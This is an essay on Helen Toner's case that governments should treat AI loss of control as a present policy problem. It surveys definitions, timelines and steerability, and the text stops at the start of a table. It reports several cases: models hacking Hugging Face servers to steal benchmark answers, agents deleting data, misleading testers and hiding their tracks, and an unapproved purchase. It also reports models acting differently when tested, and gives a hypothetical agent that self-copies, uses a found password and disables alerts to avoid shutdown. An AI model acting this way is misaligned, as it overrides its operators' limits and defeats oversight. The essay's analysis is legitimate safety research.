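# Helen Toner on AI risk: the case for treating loss of control as a present policy problem

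## Who Helen Toner is and what loss of control means

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher and the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. She argues that AI companies are building systems they do not know how to steer reliably, and that governments should already be scrutinising how the companies use those systems internally. Her concern is "loss of control", which roughly means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it and they cannot stop it. Some writers apply the phrase to incidents that engineers fix in a day, while others reserve it for events from which humanity might never recover, so people who seem to disagree about how serious the risk is may only be using different definitions.

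### Toner's career

Toner has a degree in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne and a master's in security studies from Georgetown. According to her CSET biography, she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing, studying the Chinese AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, and joined CSET at its founding in 2019.

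In September 2021, OpenAI announced Toner's appointment to its board, citing her expertise in AI policy and strategy (OpenAI, 2021). The seat was part-time and unpaid. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and she left the board soon afterwards. CSET made her its interim executive director in September 2025, and by July 2026 her title was executive director.

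### What CSET does and who pays for it

CSET has about fifty staff. Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast that they work inside a university but write for policymakers rather than academic journals, mainly about AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. The centre employs its own data scientists and translators, and in one project it went through almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders to find out which universities and smaller firms were working with the People's Liberation Army. In its early research, CSET also identified chip-making machinery as a chokepoint for China's chip industry, and export controls now cover some of that machinery.

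CSET's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55 million over five years, under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Further grants brought the total for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, according to CSET. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and calls the organisation a favourite of executives at the AI developer Anthropic. Technology companies and their founders also fund CSET. Its *Funding Policy* lists Google.org and the Musk Foundation as giving between $1 million and $10 million each, and Microsoft, Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia as giving much less.

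Critics emphasise these ties. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The funder answered that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. The polling gap is weak evidence for the charge, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending. Still, Toner once worked for the organisation that became her employer's largest donor, and that donor was worried about advanced AI before CSET existed. A reader can fairly take that as a reason to check her evidence, though it has no bearing on the quality of the evidence itself.

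CSET also says it does not advocate for policies, but Toner advocates for them in articles under her own name, so the case for acting on loss of control is best read as hers rather than the institution's.

### The systems in question

The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in mid-2025 but no longer is. Developers train such a model to learn patterns from very large amounts of data, then refine it by rewarding the outputs they like and penalising the ones they don't, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety at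 Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and Toner was one of its informal reviewers.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using a computer and other tools, with little human direction. OpenAI's Operator was an early example. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a user asked Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible.

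Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with what people intend, and a misaligned model has some tendency that conflicts with those intentions. A model can be misaligned without anything like malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location, which looked the same as learning to collect the coin until the coin was moved.

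Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by cheating. In a much-discussed case from July 2026, researchers gave two OpenAI models a series of hard cybersecurity problems, and the models broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. Toner (2026) pointed out in an opinion article for *Fortune* that OpenAI had not yet cleared one of the two models for public release.

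That also makes it a case of internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own AI systems, including unreleased ones, inside the company. Besides testing their models, leading developers use them to help with the research that produces the next generation, so a model may be doing consequential work before anyone outside has seen it.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control twice, in slightly different words. Their chapter on the subject defines it as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary changes the last condition to "no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but regaining control might be extremely costly even though everybody knows how to do it. That case would meet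 the chapter's definition but not the glossary's.

Either way the bar is high, and deliberately so. The authors separate these scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems, which they treat as a problem of reliability. They also set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control withers without any system resisting it. The active kind requires three things together:

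- The system has abilities that could undermine control, such as evading monitoring or copying itself to new machines.
- It has a propensity to use them in that way, whether through misalignment or because someone told it to.
- People have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

According to a February 2026 assessment, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That assessment can become outdated quickly, unlike the definition of loss of control.

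Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, begin by complaining that nobody agrees on what "loss of control" means. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, speaks of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes a model that cheats on a test. Definitions have continued to vary since. IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, and doesn't mention whether control can be regained.

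They grade events instead of setting a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then placed each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which produced three grades.

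*Deviation* covers harm that is small and easy to contain, and the authors do not count it as loss of control. Their examples include an agent that deleted a company's entire database after being told to change nothing, and Operator's unapproved purchase. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

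The border between Deviation and Bounded lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. In a 2011 assessment of national risks, the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that for inflation. To plot costs that differ so widely, they use a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

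A score of 100 corresponds to $550 trillion, the top of the scale, where the extinction scenarios sit. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62.

The scheme is useful, mostly because it names the large middle ground between a deleted database and human extinction. Its lower threshold is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The same 2011 assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so an AI system that caused a $500 million blackout could be a national-level event by that standard and still be only a Deviation. The absence of small scenarios from the sample is also weak evidence, since people who write about AI disasters tend to pick large ones. The paper is open about the limits of its method, but it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so in practice the two axes measure the same thing. An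 agent that destroys $2 billion of data in ten minutes and then halts on command is above the threshold, even though it was easy to stop.

### Limited and lasting loss of control

The more useful question for the dispute over Toner's argument is whether people can get control back. *Limited loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it at once, but they can regain control later. *Lasting loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The lasting sense follows the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, and the limited sense covers the serious incidents they leave out. A lasting loss need not be permanent, because people may eventually find a way to regain control that nobody could see at the time.

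A hypothetical case shows how the schemes differ. A retailer gives an agent the job of cutting its cloud-computing bill. A nightly routine keeps shutting the agent down before it finishes, so it uses a password from an old file to copy itself to a second account. It also switches off the alert that would have warned the engineers, who don't notice until morning. Each time they close a copy, another starts up, and they take nine hours to find the password and cancel it. Lost orders and overtime cost the retailer $200,000, which scores 36 on the logarithmic scale.

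If the copies spread to rented servers in dozens of countries, and removing them took months and cost $20 billion, the score would be 70.

| Definition | Nine hours, $200,000 | Months, $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, chapter | Not loss of control | Loss of control, because recovery is extremely costly |
| Bengio and colleagues, glossary | Not loss of control | Loss of control only if there was no clear path to recovery |
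| EU code, read literally | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, so not loss of control | Bounded loss of control |
| Limited or lasting | Limited | Limited if the engineers could see how to finish the job, lasting if not |

People disagree about whether the small version counts as loss of control. The retailer's engineers would surely say that they had lost control of something for nine hours, but two of the most careful documents on the subject define the term in a way that excludes the incident. Operator's purchase doesn't meet even the limited definition, because it was a single unwanted act that was over before anyone tried to stop it.

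Public debate seldom distinguishes between the limited and lasting senses of loss of control. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) is a notice of an interview that Toner gave to the *New York Times* in August, and its title is the newspaper's headline. A reader could defend the headline in the limited sense, but in the lasting sense it would mean something far more serious than the hacking and deception discussed in the interview.

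No definition can settle how much the small cases reveal about the large one. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. They also warn that control could be lost gradually, which would make the moment of loss hard to pinpoint, especially in advance. Bengio and colleagues are more reserved, finding too little evidence to determine whether and how today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control.

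People disagree widely about which policies should follow from that uncertainty. Toner thinks governments should begin overseeing what AI companies do internally with their most advanced systems, before anyone has settled how likely the worst outcomes are. Advocates of a halt think oversight is too weak a response to a danger this large, and want companies to stop developing more capable AI. Others think governments should prioritize harms other than loss of control. Many developers want to continue under their own safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a framework that Platformer describes as an effort at self-regulation. If a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

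## Toner's argument that governments should act on loss of control now

Toner's case for early action is spread across testimony, essays and interviews from 2024 to 2026. Put together, it has four main premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build machines that outperform people at most intellectual work. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, put this to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024.
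2. Nobody knows how to steer such machines reliably. Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, her online newsletter, took this up in an April essay called "The core challenge of AI alignment is 'steerability'".
3. Even cautious forecasts put such machines close enough that governments need to prepare. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, had argued this two days earlier.
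4. Today's AI agents already show early forms of the problem. Toner discussed recent cases in August 2026 on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast.

These four claims don't by themselves show that governments should act rather than leave the matter to the companies. In her Senate testimony, Toner adds that commercial pressure stops companies from being careful enough, and that some useful government measures are modest enough to take before anyone knows which forecasts are right.

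### What the companies are trying to build

The claim about the companies' goal is the easiest to establish, because they state it publicly. The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the same hearing, quoted the company's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Toner listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as companies with this aim. She told the senators that the scientists and engineers at these companies were entirely serious about AGI, although people in Washington often took talk of it for science fiction or marketing. Many at the companies thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

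A company can try to build something and fail. Toner also conceded that experts disagree about what would count as AGI. She answered that policymakers don't need to settle the definition, because billions of dollars and thousands of very capable people are going into machines that can do a growing share of human work, and the effort seems to be succeeding. Her answer seems right, if incomplete. Governments can oversee a project without knowing whether it will succeed, just as inspectors visit a chemical plant whether or not it is likely to meet its production targets.

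The testimony is more worrying about the conditions for this work. Experts had no agreed method for comparing models' abilities, measuring how quickly they were approaching AGI, or assessing their risks, so there was no neutral way to settle wild disagreements between them. Methods for managing the risks were just as immature. Toner described the training that discourages chatbots from saying forbidden things as a bandaid, unlikely to hold as the underlying systems became smarter. The companies were also competing for customers, investors and staff. In some of them, she said, the launch date determined how much safety work people could fit in, and she asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

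She added that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". The written testimony gives no example, and Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute at the company, so sceptical readers may want to discount it. Her point about incentives doesn't depend on this remark, since anyone can see the competition from outside.

Toner also quoted industry leaders on the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Such numbers are guesses, and Toner says nobody has a method for producing better ones. But they make it harder to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders.

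### Steering and choosing a destination

Toner's essay on steerability is subtitled "'Steered to where' is a different question from 'steerable at all'". An AI system is steerable if developers can make it reliably pursue any chosen aim. Whose aims it should serve is a separate, political question. People who disagree about those aims still all need the system to be steerable, just as passengers who disagree about where to go all need a car that steers.

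Real cases can involve both problems. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Most of the criticism was about the destination, since somebody had apparently picked a political message for a huge audience. But the steering was also poor, because a person who wanted to spread that message effectively would hardly have wanted it in answers about baseball.

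The distinction answers a common objection, that aligning AI with "human values" makes no sense because humans disagree about values. Even an employer, a government and a charity with opposed aims would all want a system that does what they ask. But the steerability premise doesn't cover what people ask for, and a perfectly steerable system would follow a dictator's instructions as reliably as anyone else's.

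Some researchers think steering these systems has become much easier, so it may no longer be true that nobody knows how to do it. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what they meant or wanted, and that now anyone can. Much of the older literature on AI risk assumed that this was impossible. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports two changes of mind that would have been surprising a few years ago. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

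These are real reasons for optimism, and good grounds for giving up the idea of AI as a machine that takes every instruction with disastrous literalness. But an AI can understand an instruction without following it, just as an employee who has read the expenses policy can still file false claims. Dalrymple's lower figure also still puts the chance of extinction between one in 20 and one in 12, far more than governments tolerate from other technologies.

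Other researchers, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, are pleased with today's models but worried about later ones. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done and that it is unlikely to be finished in time at the current rate. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told NPR that "we don't yet know how to safely control them" (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026).

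Toner's argument requires only that nobody has a reliable method for systems more capable than people. That premise holds up, although it would be wrong to claim that nobody has made progress.

### Whether AI will remain a tool

People who think of AI as a tool have little reason to worry about steerability, since a tool has no aims of its own. In June 2025, Toner wrote on Bluesky that she had been thinking about how central the phrase "AI is just a tool" is to disagreements about AI's future. She explained why she doubts the phrase will stay true in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), a talk she gave that May and then published in her newsletter.

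Toner began by taking seriously the view that AI is a tool. This view fit nearly all AI systems of the time. A ChatGPT user, for example, opens the app, asks a question, gets an answer and closes the app. She quoted the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". She also cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who expects future systems to be safe because people will set their objectives and guardrails. If they are right, Toner said, what matters is who uses AI and for what, and failures will be much like those of older technologies.

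Her first doubt is about how developers make these systems. Engineers understand each component of a smartphone and how the components fit together. An AI developer instead runs an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the result seems to work, and nobody can explain the result piece by piece. Researchers say such systems are grown rather than built. This lack of understanding is weak evidence by itself, since aspirin was a good tool for the roughly seventy years that doctors prescribed it before anyone worked out how it acts on the body.

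Situational awareness is more unusual. The term means that a system can take account of the situation it is in, and doesn't imply consciousness. Some models notice that a strange scenario looks like a test, remark on it, and then behave differently. A phone, by contrast, can't detect that an engineer is testing it and become more waterproof in response. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. That's a problem for any policy that relies on pre-deployment testing, the safety tests that developers run before releasing a model to the public.

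Toner's strongest reason is that companies have a commercial incentive to build highly autonomous systems. Customers will pay a lot for a system that can finish a large, vaguely specified task with little supervision. She expects companies to build such systems if they can, unless somebody intervenes. This argument assumes ordinary commercial behaviour and doesn't depend on anything mysterious inside the model. A highly autonomous, general system working in a complicated setting would no longer be much like a tool that people pick up and put down.

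It also means that staying with tools is partly a choice. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, treats "Tool AI" as a design goal. Aguirre considers autonomy, generality and very high capability. A system with one of these properties, such as a bidding bot that is autonomous but narrow and not especially capable, is the least troubling. A system with two is riskier and takes serious effort to manage, and a system with all three could become an uncontrollable rival to people. Toner also allowed that society might decide against building the most autonomous systems, or that they might turn out to be infeasible. Since her talk, the market has moved toward more autonomous systems, and by July 2026 she was describing agents that operate a computer much as a person does.

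Toner's argument does not require AI to have a will of its own. She quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who makes the larger claim that systems trained on a broad range of hard tasks will develop a "volition for independence". She also suggested a possibility between this and a mere tool, in which AI is an optimisation process, like a market or a bureaucracy. Nobody thinks a hospital's administration has a mind, but if ministers set a target for waiting times, managers may start keeping patients on an unofficial list before they join the official one. It makes sense to ask what such a system is optimising for and what it will probably do next. Reward hacking fits this description well, which is enough to make steerability a practical question.

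### What the early cases add

By August 2026, Toner could point to actual incidents as well as expectations. The episode notes for the Klein interview raise the question of why AI products keep lying, cheating and stealing when the companies that make them don't want them to. A few weeks earlier, in her article about the Hugging Face hack, Toner had mentioned agents that deleted data they were supposed to leave alone, renamed files to mislead human testers and covered their tracks. She wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like the hack, and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". She also gave an interview to Australian television that August about fears that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, according to CSET's *AI models engage in ‘harmful activity directed at real people’* (2026).

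These cases are good evidence that steering sometimes fails today, even at companies that badly want it to succeed. It is less clear how much they reveal about a lasting loss of control. Hubinger's essay is useful here because he is worried about the future, yet he counts reward hacking among the problems that developers can detect and then train away. If those were the only problems, he would expect developers to succeed, although he thinks they could still fail embarrassingly. He fears that alignment may turn out to be much harder.

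On that view, the incidents support Toner's argument less than the headlines suggest. They are failures that people were able to find, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. An optimist will say that detection and repair are working, and a pessimist will say that we are seeing only the clumsy cases. I doubt the incidents alone can settle this, but either side should want someone outside the companies to be able to investigate.

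### How long governments need

Toner's essay on timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, is mainly about how the meaning of "long" has changed. Its opening, which appears in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, describes a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. At the time, people with "short" timelines thought it might come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing at once, because the preparations could take decades. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and wanted to concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Toner thinks the debate was sensible on both sides.

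By 2025 the forecasts of industry leaders and traditional sceptics mostly fell between three and 20 years. Timelines described as "long" were now roughly what used to count as short. Toner concluded that work on measuring, understanding and controlling AI should start immediately.

One commenter in the forum thread replied that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew in technology circles. Two months earlier, the commenter said, a room full of computational physicists had laughed out loud when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. That was in early 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but the comment is a fair warning about whose forecasts people choose to count. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave an even chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116. The figure matches a 2023 survey by Katja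 Grace and colleagues. When that survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2047. A 69-year gap between answers to two similar questions suggests that nobody should rely heavily on either number.

The forecasts matter because governments are slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models began five years and three months later, in August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Another government that took as long would have to start by the dates in the right-hand column to have its powers in place before advanced AI arrived. Those dates assume that advanced AI arrives in the middle of each forecast year. The forecasts other than Toner's come from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord.

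| Forecast | Arrival | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Near end of the range in Toner's essay | 2028 | April 2023 |
| Median of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario | 2030 | April 2025 |
| Ord's own median | 2038 | April 2033 |
| Far end of the range in Toner's essay, and median of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | 2045 | April 2040 |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the forecasters have different events in mind. Kokotajlo's is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Erdil's is the full automation of remote work, and Ord's is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Still, the table shows that the lead-time argument is weaker than it first appears. A government starting now is already too late for a law on the European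 timetable if either of the two earlier forecasts is right, but could wait for years if either of the later ones is.

The European timetable may also be the wrong one to use. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The EU took about three years and eight months if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when such models became a public concern. Using that figure would move each date in the table about a year and a half later. Governments can also act without passing a law. Toner reports that the White House took a hands-off approach throughout 2025 but shifted within a few months in 2026 to effectively requiring safety tests before the release of cutting-edge models.

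The White House's speed is probably the best counterexample to her argument about lead time. But to move quickly, it relied on tests of products before release, which left out what companies do with unreleased models. Science takes longer still, and a presidential order can't produce a good measurement method within a few months.

Ord offers a better reason not to wait. He thinks people should hold broad timelines, with some probability on both early and late dates. His own 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. Even Kokotajlo, whose most likely year is 2028, gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then and puts 10% on dates more than 25 years away. The uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. Ord compares a minister who picks a comfortable forecast to a mayor whose town is beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next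 year, and who carries on as if it won't erupt because experts say it might not.

Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If he is right, a law that a government begins drafting today on the European timetable has roughly that chance of taking effect too late, even though his median date is more than a decade away.

### From accidents to loss of control

On the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast in 2025, Toner recalled that when she started working on AI, around 2016, she thought very advanced systems were likely enough in the next couple of decades to be worth preparing for, which counted as a short timeline then. She still held much the same view in 2025 but no longer thought of herself as having short timelines, because the phrase had come to mean expecting superintelligence before the end of the 2020s. She also said she went into the field because she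 expected a huge transformation in her lifetime and wanted to help it go better, not because she believed AI would definitely kill everyone.

Toner's earlier work was about more ordinary failures. In "AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat", a 2021 CSET brief, she and Zachary Arnold described three ways in which machine-learning systems go wrong. A system may fail in conditions it hasn't met before (a failure of robustness). It may do what its designers asked for instead of what they wanted (a failure of specification). Or people may be unable to monitor and understand it well enough to know whether it is working (a failure of assurance). Arnold and Toner illustrated these with hypothetical accidents and called for more safety research, better standards and testing, and a way to share information about incidents.

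Reward hacking is a failure of specification, so the arguments of 2026 connect directly to the brief. In an ordinary accident, the system breaks, someone notices, and engineers switch it off, but an agent that hides what it has done can make the failure harder to notice.

In her April 2024 TED talk, *How to govern AI — even if it's hard to predict*, Toner said that even experts don't fully understand AI, but that governments can still make sensible policy if they aim to adapt as they learn. She kept that theme in her Senate testimony five months later but gave much more attention to what AI companies were trying to build and the pressure they were under. Her 2025 essays also discussed steerability and the new meaning of "long" timelines, and in 2026 she turned to internal deployment.

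Toner's concern has broadened from accidents in products that people already use to include the behaviour of unreleased systems and the companies that run them. She has fairly consistently favoured modest, adaptable measures. I think this consistency counts in her favour, because she was recommending some of these measures before it became fashionable to predict that advanced AI would arrive soon.

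### Catastrophe without Skynet

At an Axios event in June 2024, Toner complained that when people hear "existential risk" they "just think Skynet, and robots shooting humans". (Skynet is the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.) She thought AI could lead to bad outcomes in many other ways, and that focusing on such specific stories did everyone a disservice. In the Senate that September, she described one of these other ways, in which people gradually hand over control to machines until they one day find that they have no control over their own future.

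Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed a similar idea in detail in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do all that work more cheaply, that need fades, and ordinary people lose much of the influence they have without voting or protesting. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens' education, and one that lives on taxes from automated companies might do the same. Changes in one system can also weaken human influence over the others, as when rich automated firms lobby the state for rules that speed up automation.

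People could end up with almost no say in what happens to them even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Toner's one-sentence remark to the senators is compatible with this, but she didn't spell out a mechanism. Her comparison of AI to a market or a bureaucracy comes closer, since both can keep going in a direction that none of their members would choose.

The comparison shows a limit of her main argument. Steerability would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, and might speed it up, because firms and governments would give more work to systems they trusted. Inspecting how AI companies use their unreleased models wouldn't catch it either, since most of the damage would happen in the open, in ordinary businesses and public offices. Anyone who finds the gradual scenario most plausible should probably want policies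 on employment, taxation and political power as well as oversight of AI companies.

### If advanced AI is a long way off

If the sceptics are right and machines that outperform people at most intellectual work are 40 years away, Toner's claim about timelines is false and the case for hurrying to prevent a lasting loss of control is much weaker. Rules that closely fit the present may also be useless by then. As Ord points out, the longer advanced AI takes, the more the technology, leading companies and governments of that time will differ from today's. The EU's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT, needed substantial additions within two years.

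Part of the argument still holds without any forecast about AGI. People already use agents that they can't reliably steer, and one company's unreleased model has helped to break into another company's servers. A government has reason to want to know about that. Toner made the same point to the senators when she described her proposals as light-touch measures that would also help with the problems of less advanced AI. Incident reporting and funding for measurement research would have some value even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. An expensive licensing system justified only by the risk of superintelligence would be much harder to defend.

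Toner's argument depends most on her claims about steering and commercial pressure. If developers found a reliable way to steer their most capable systems, the remaining dispute would be about whose aims those systems should serve and about the slower kinds of disempowerment. If companies could be trusted to slow down whenever their safety work fell behind, governments would have less to add. Toner can be wrong by decades about when human-level AI will arrive and still be right that someone outside the companies should be watching what their agents do.

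## Why Toner opposes tight central control of AI

In two essays from the spring of 2025, Toner argued that strict control over who has powerful AI would probably fail, and that a government determined to make it work would have to sacrifice freedoms worth protecting. She shares many of the fears of those who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe by keeping dangerous models in a few trusted hands indefinitely, or by stopping companies from developing more capable AI at all.

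### Why restrictions wear out

Toner begins *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* with reasoning that is common among people who work on AI safety. As AI gets better at coding and science, hacking a power grid or releasing a new bioweapon could become much easier. Terrorist groups exist, so somebody will try. Nobody can reliably stop them yet, and a single success might kill millions of people. On this view, governments must therefore prevent such AI from spreading, much as they try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

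Toner accepts the premises of the argument for tight central control but rejects its conclusion because of how costs change. Training the best model takes more chips and expertise each year, but once a company has reached a given level of ability, the price of matching it falls quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a model Anthropic released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cost of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's model and $0.28 for DeepSeek's, at advertised prices.

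Policymakers can therefore have two very different targets. A *frontier target* is to keep track of whichever systems are most advanced at the time. Those systems need enormous computing clusters, which are hard to hide. A *fixed-capability target* is to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from people who would use it. That ability may need a world-class cluster at first, but Toner says something similar can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

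She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons worked this way, with bomb-makers needing less uranium every year, and at lower levels of enrichment. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more and more people while catching a smaller share of the bombs.

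According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation, and governments could enforce it only because weapons depend on a scarce physical material. The chips used for frontier AI are also scarce, but a government trying to suppress an AI capability that runs on a laptop would have to police laptops.

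### Adaptation buffers

Toner complains that many open-source advocates stop at the conclusion that control won't work and so governments shouldn't try it, which does nothing about the hackers and terrorists. She proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its becoming cheap and widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to pay more attention to adaptation, as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

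Toner suggests preparing for cyberattacks by training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For bioweapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

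Many of these measures have little to do with AI. On the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, Toner said that defenders often need well-designed tools more than they need the most advanced model, because the people who run water treatment plants are not AI specialists. She also rejected the view that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because even if that is true in the long run, a disaffected teenager can start using a new model much sooner than thousands of infrastructure companies can go through their old code. She expects a dangerous transition period, which she thinks is easier to plan for than a permanent state of danger.

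There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. If companies keep a frontier model private for months or years before anyone releases an equivalent, attackers have to wait longer, and Toner supports that kind of delay. Better forecasting also lets defenders start sooner, perhaps before the capability has fully arrived.

### A case from 2026

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack without help, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

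Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave about 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in important software. Meanwhile, Chinese companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished the same attack in one of ten attempts. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Only closed models had finished it before.

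| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
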